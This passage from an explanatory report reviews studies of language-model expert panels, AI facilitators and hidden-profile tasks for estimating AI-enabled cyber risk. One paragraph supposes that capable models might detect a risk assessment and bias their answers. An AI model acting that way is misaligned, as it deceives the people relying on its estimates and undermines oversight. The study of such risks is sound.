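In Scalable Delphi, language models play every part, including the organiser's. Five personas read the same evidence, and each writes an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons. A mediator then summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without identifying who made them. The personas revise their answers, which are then combined using a mean or median.

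Lorenz and Fritz checked accuracy on questions with known answers, using published scores from three cybersecurity benchmarks. On Cybench, for example, the panel saw the scores of 19 AI systems and estimated the score of a twentieth. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 playing the experts, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98 across the three benchmarks. The average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average score of the other systems.

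This accuracy depended heavily on information the models already had about well-known AI systems. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. The panels also used only one round for these questions, so the results don't show whether exchanging reasons helps. Predicting a benchmark score from 19 similar scores is also much easier than judging how often criminals will break into real companies.

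Lorenz and Fritz compared their panels with human ones on questions without known answers. In SaferAI's malware pilot, the two human groups' estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. Group A saw more danger, and the estimates from GPT-5.1's panel were 5.0 points from that group's, while those from Claude Opus 4.1's panel were 12.8 points away. But SaferAI's own simulated experts had resembled the more conservative humans. So the choice of model may determine which human group a simulated panel's estimates are closer to.

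The simulated panels and the human groups differed most on a puzzle called Unbreakable. If an AI system could solve it, the simulated panels put the criminals' chance of success at 51 to 61 per cent, while the human groups put it at 30 to 39 per cent. Human experts had pointed out that the puzzle takes a long time to solve but isn't technically very hard. Lorenz and Fritz suggest this may explain the gap. If so, the humans had noticed something useful that the simulated experts missed.

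Written reasoning did help explain another gap, in the ransomware scenario, where the simulated experts' estimates of the ransom were below the starting figure. Their instructions listed a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. Four of the five personas on each model had multiplied the two, which gives $165,000, although the question was about the average payment alone. After the researchers clarified the question, GPT-5.1's panel came within 6 per cent of the human median at every level of AI ability. One of SaferAI's human specialists had also given an estimate about a third of the starting figure, and if that estimate was for the ransom, the same ambiguity could explain it.

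Simulated panels are also easy to update. Lorenz and Fritz used simulated experts to repeat a 2019 expert study of how melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. When they added observations published later, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11 to 28 per cent. Someone could update a simulated panel with the result of the replica test in the same way.

### Closer on probabilities than on quantities

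Murray and colleagues compared their simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware attack with those of the nine human specialists. The simulated probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, and never more than 15 per cent away. For quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage per attack, the simulated estimates were often lower, by up to 70 per cent.

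Because the model multiplies its factors, such differences compound. If two factors are each 70 per cent lower, their product is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, of what it would have been. In some comparisons, the human experts' answers implied an increase in total harm more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' answers did.

The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the human experts did, perhaps because the personas were too similar. As the hypothetical AI system became more capable, human estimates of total harm included more extreme possibilities, but the simulated ones showed no clear pattern. Close agreement among copies of one model is therefore poor evidence that the answer is certain. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from differences between models.

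The two panels' reasons are perhaps more revealing than their numbers. Both doubted that technical help from AI would bring many new groups into ransomware. In the human workshop, one expert mentioned that LockBit, a criminal group that supplies ransomware to others, had required new partners to deposit one bitcoin. Participants also noted that eight sellers of access to hacked networks account for 80 per cent of all listings. The summary of the simulated experts' reasons refers more generally to organisation, criminal contacts and resources of around $1 million, a figure that also appears in the scenario's description of the attackers. The model may well have had the information about LockBit's deposit, but it was a human expert who raised it.

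### Agreement between panels that missed the same fact

Suppose an organiser checks a simulated panel against the panel of nine. The laboratory specialist doesn't mention her test and gives way to the others, so the human panel settles on 60 per cent. The simulated panel, working from the same benchmark scores, also estimates 60. The estimates match, but neither takes the test into account. If she had described it and persuaded her colleagues, the human estimate would have risen to 90 and the simulated panel would have looked 30 points less accurate.

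A simulated panel judged by its agreement with human experts therefore scores best when the humans have no private evidence or don't use it. In log-odds, a human expert with private evidence should report s + uᵢ, while a simulated expert with only the shared evidence reports s. Agreement can show whether the simulated panel understood the question, but it can't show that the panel found anything the humans had overlooked.

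A difference between the simulated and human panels can be more informative. In the earlier example, four experts each estimated a 25 per cent chance of serious uplift towards a biological weapon, although the shared evidence supported only 10 per cent. A simulated panel that had read only the shared evidence might estimate 10 per cent, and the gap would be a reason to ask the human experts what else they knew. The simulated estimate would also provide the baseline for the corrected sum of log-odds.

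But that correction is very sensitive to errors in the baseline, and the two models in the ransomware study typically differed by about five points. The simulated estimate is therefore more useful as a prompt for questions than as an input to the formula.

Simulated panels on AI risk have a further problem, which Jackson and colleagues call "epistemic circularity". The systems estimating the risk are of the same kind as the systems being assessed. More capable models might detect such an assessment and give biased answers. Some participants in their workshop worried about the lack of validation, but many also wanted to test the approach because qualified human experts are scarce.

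### Models that keep facts to themselves

Researchers can give models different facts to test whether they pool information. Li and colleagues did this with 15 models and 65 hidden-profile tasks, including the village evacuation. When the facts were split among copies of a model, their average accuracy after discussion was 30.1 per cent. A single copy with all the facts scored 80.7 per cent. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67 per cent with split facts, 31 points below its score with full information.

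Discussion helped larger groups less, raising accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. Telling copies of GPT-4.1 to share all their information raised their accuracy on three tasks from 23 to 47 per cent, still well below the 73 per cent they reached when given all the facts.

The researchers then tried more forceful remedies on 18 tasks:

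| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra copy summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every copy discloses all its facts first | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the structured exchange, each copy shared one or two relevant facts and a reason the most popular option might be wrong. After two rounds, each copy summarised the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then voted. The copies didn't need to know that their facts differed. The procedure resembles the nominal group technique's round of reporting, but also requires participants to criticise the most popular option.

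Full disclosure worked far better for these models than for the students in Faulmüller and colleagues' experiments, most of whom kept a wrong first choice even after reading everything. Part of the difference comes from how Li and colleagues chose their tasks. They generated 57 of the 65 with GPT-4.1 and kept only those the model usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when the facts were split. With AI risk, people who read all the evidence may still reach the wrong answer.

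In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) went further and let a controller manage the discussion. After each message, every copy gives a probability for each answer. The controller then requests either a challenge or clarification from the copy that disagrees most with the group, or new evidence from the copy that has spoken least.

Across 12 models, a controller with simple fixed rules averaged 83 per cent. The average was 26 per cent when the copies spoke in a fixed order, and about 70 per cent when models had all the facts but no discussion. The comparison may be unfair, because the controllers' scores appear to be fractions of 45 tasks and the others fractions of 65. The method also tries several possible next steps and compares their results before choosing one, which nobody can do with a human panel.

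Even so, a human facilitator could borrow the rule about who speaks and ask the quietest member for a fact that nobody has mentioned. This would work even when all the estimates agree and Delphi has no outliers to question. In the Consilience experiments, accuracy fell most when the researchers removed the action that brings in members who have said little.

### Forecasts before and after deliberation

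Groups of models can also forecast probabilities together. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested groups of three models on 202 forecasting questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Each model made a forecast, read the group's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others contained three copies of one of these models. Either all three received the same background information, or each received a different part of it.

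The table shows each group's log loss, where lower is better. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the group's median forecast gave to the actual outcome.

| Group | Background information | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three different models | Split | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 |
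| Three copies of one model | Split | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant. It is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from about 60.6 to 61.8 per cent. Copies of one model did not improve after reading each other's reasons.

If pooling facts were valuable, deliberation should have helped most when the models had different information. It didn't, but the experiment couldn't really test this, because the background information had not significantly improved the first forecasts either, so the models had little worth pooling. The small gain from mixing models may have come from the models correcting each other's reasoning.

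### A language model in the chair

A model can also help experts talk to each other instead of replacing them. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 281 groups of five people choose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a message encouraging them to share what they knew, and others had a human or GPT-4o as facilitator. The facilitators knew none of the facts. Their job was to hear from everyone and keep track of the pros and cons.

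As a facilitator, GPT-4o got groups to share more information, mainly by drawing in the least active members. But neither the human nor the AI facilitator significantly improved the groups' decisions. In several experiments with advocates and training, sharing more information also wasn't enough to improve decisions.

A later trial had a better result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose between candidates for a university job. GPT-5 followed each group's chat and decided when to summarise it, prompt a quiet member or argue for another candidate. In some groups everyone saw its messages, while in others it messaged each member privately.

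| Facilitation | Groups unanimously choosing the best candidate | Private facts mentioned about that candidate (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 1.7 |
| Private messages | 56.5% | 1.9 |
| Messages to the whole group | 56.5% | 2.3 |

Both kinds of facilitation were equally successful, although only messages to the whole group significantly increased the number of private facts mentioned. Something other than disclosure must therefore have helped. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may have come from winning over a last dissenter who happened to be wrong. On a risk panel, the last dissenter could be the laboratory specialist, who may be right.

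Córdova and colleagues also set an easier task. In the trial by Alsobay and colleagues, every member's own facts favoured the same wrong city, but Córdova and colleagues gave each member facts that favoured a different candidate, so one person in every group started with a reason to choose correctly. Their participants also knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so they had little to argue about once the ratings were in the chat. The newer model and its better-timed messages may have helped too, but we can't separate these explanations using only the two trials.

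### A language model that reads the reasons

A model could also read the experts' written reasons between two rounds of estimates and flag facts that only one person mentions. For the panel of nine, it would list every factual claim, group those that mean the same thing and count how many experts made each one. All nine might mention the public benchmark scores, and only one the replica test. The organiser could then send the rarely mentioned facts to everyone before the final estimates. A summary of the panel's main views, by contrast, tends to favour what many people said and can leave out one person's evidence, as the AI-generated summary did in the Delphi study of 24 AI risks.

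Matching the claims is the hard part. A model might count one trial as four because four experts describe it in different words, or merge four similar trials into one. It would make fewer of these mistakes if the experts named their sources. The organiser should also check the flagged facts with the people who wrote them, since a fact may be unique because someone misremembered it.

The model can only find what the experts write down. Lorenz and Fritz used a language model to sort the reasons from SaferAI's ransomware study into 11 patterns of argument, such as pointing to a technical limit. The human experts' reasons averaged 234 characters, or about 40 words. In that space, an expert can mention that a system broke into eleven of twelve replica networks, but has little room to describe the networks' defences. If the specialist writes only "strong recent test results", a model could still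 flag the phrase so the organiser can ask which results she means.
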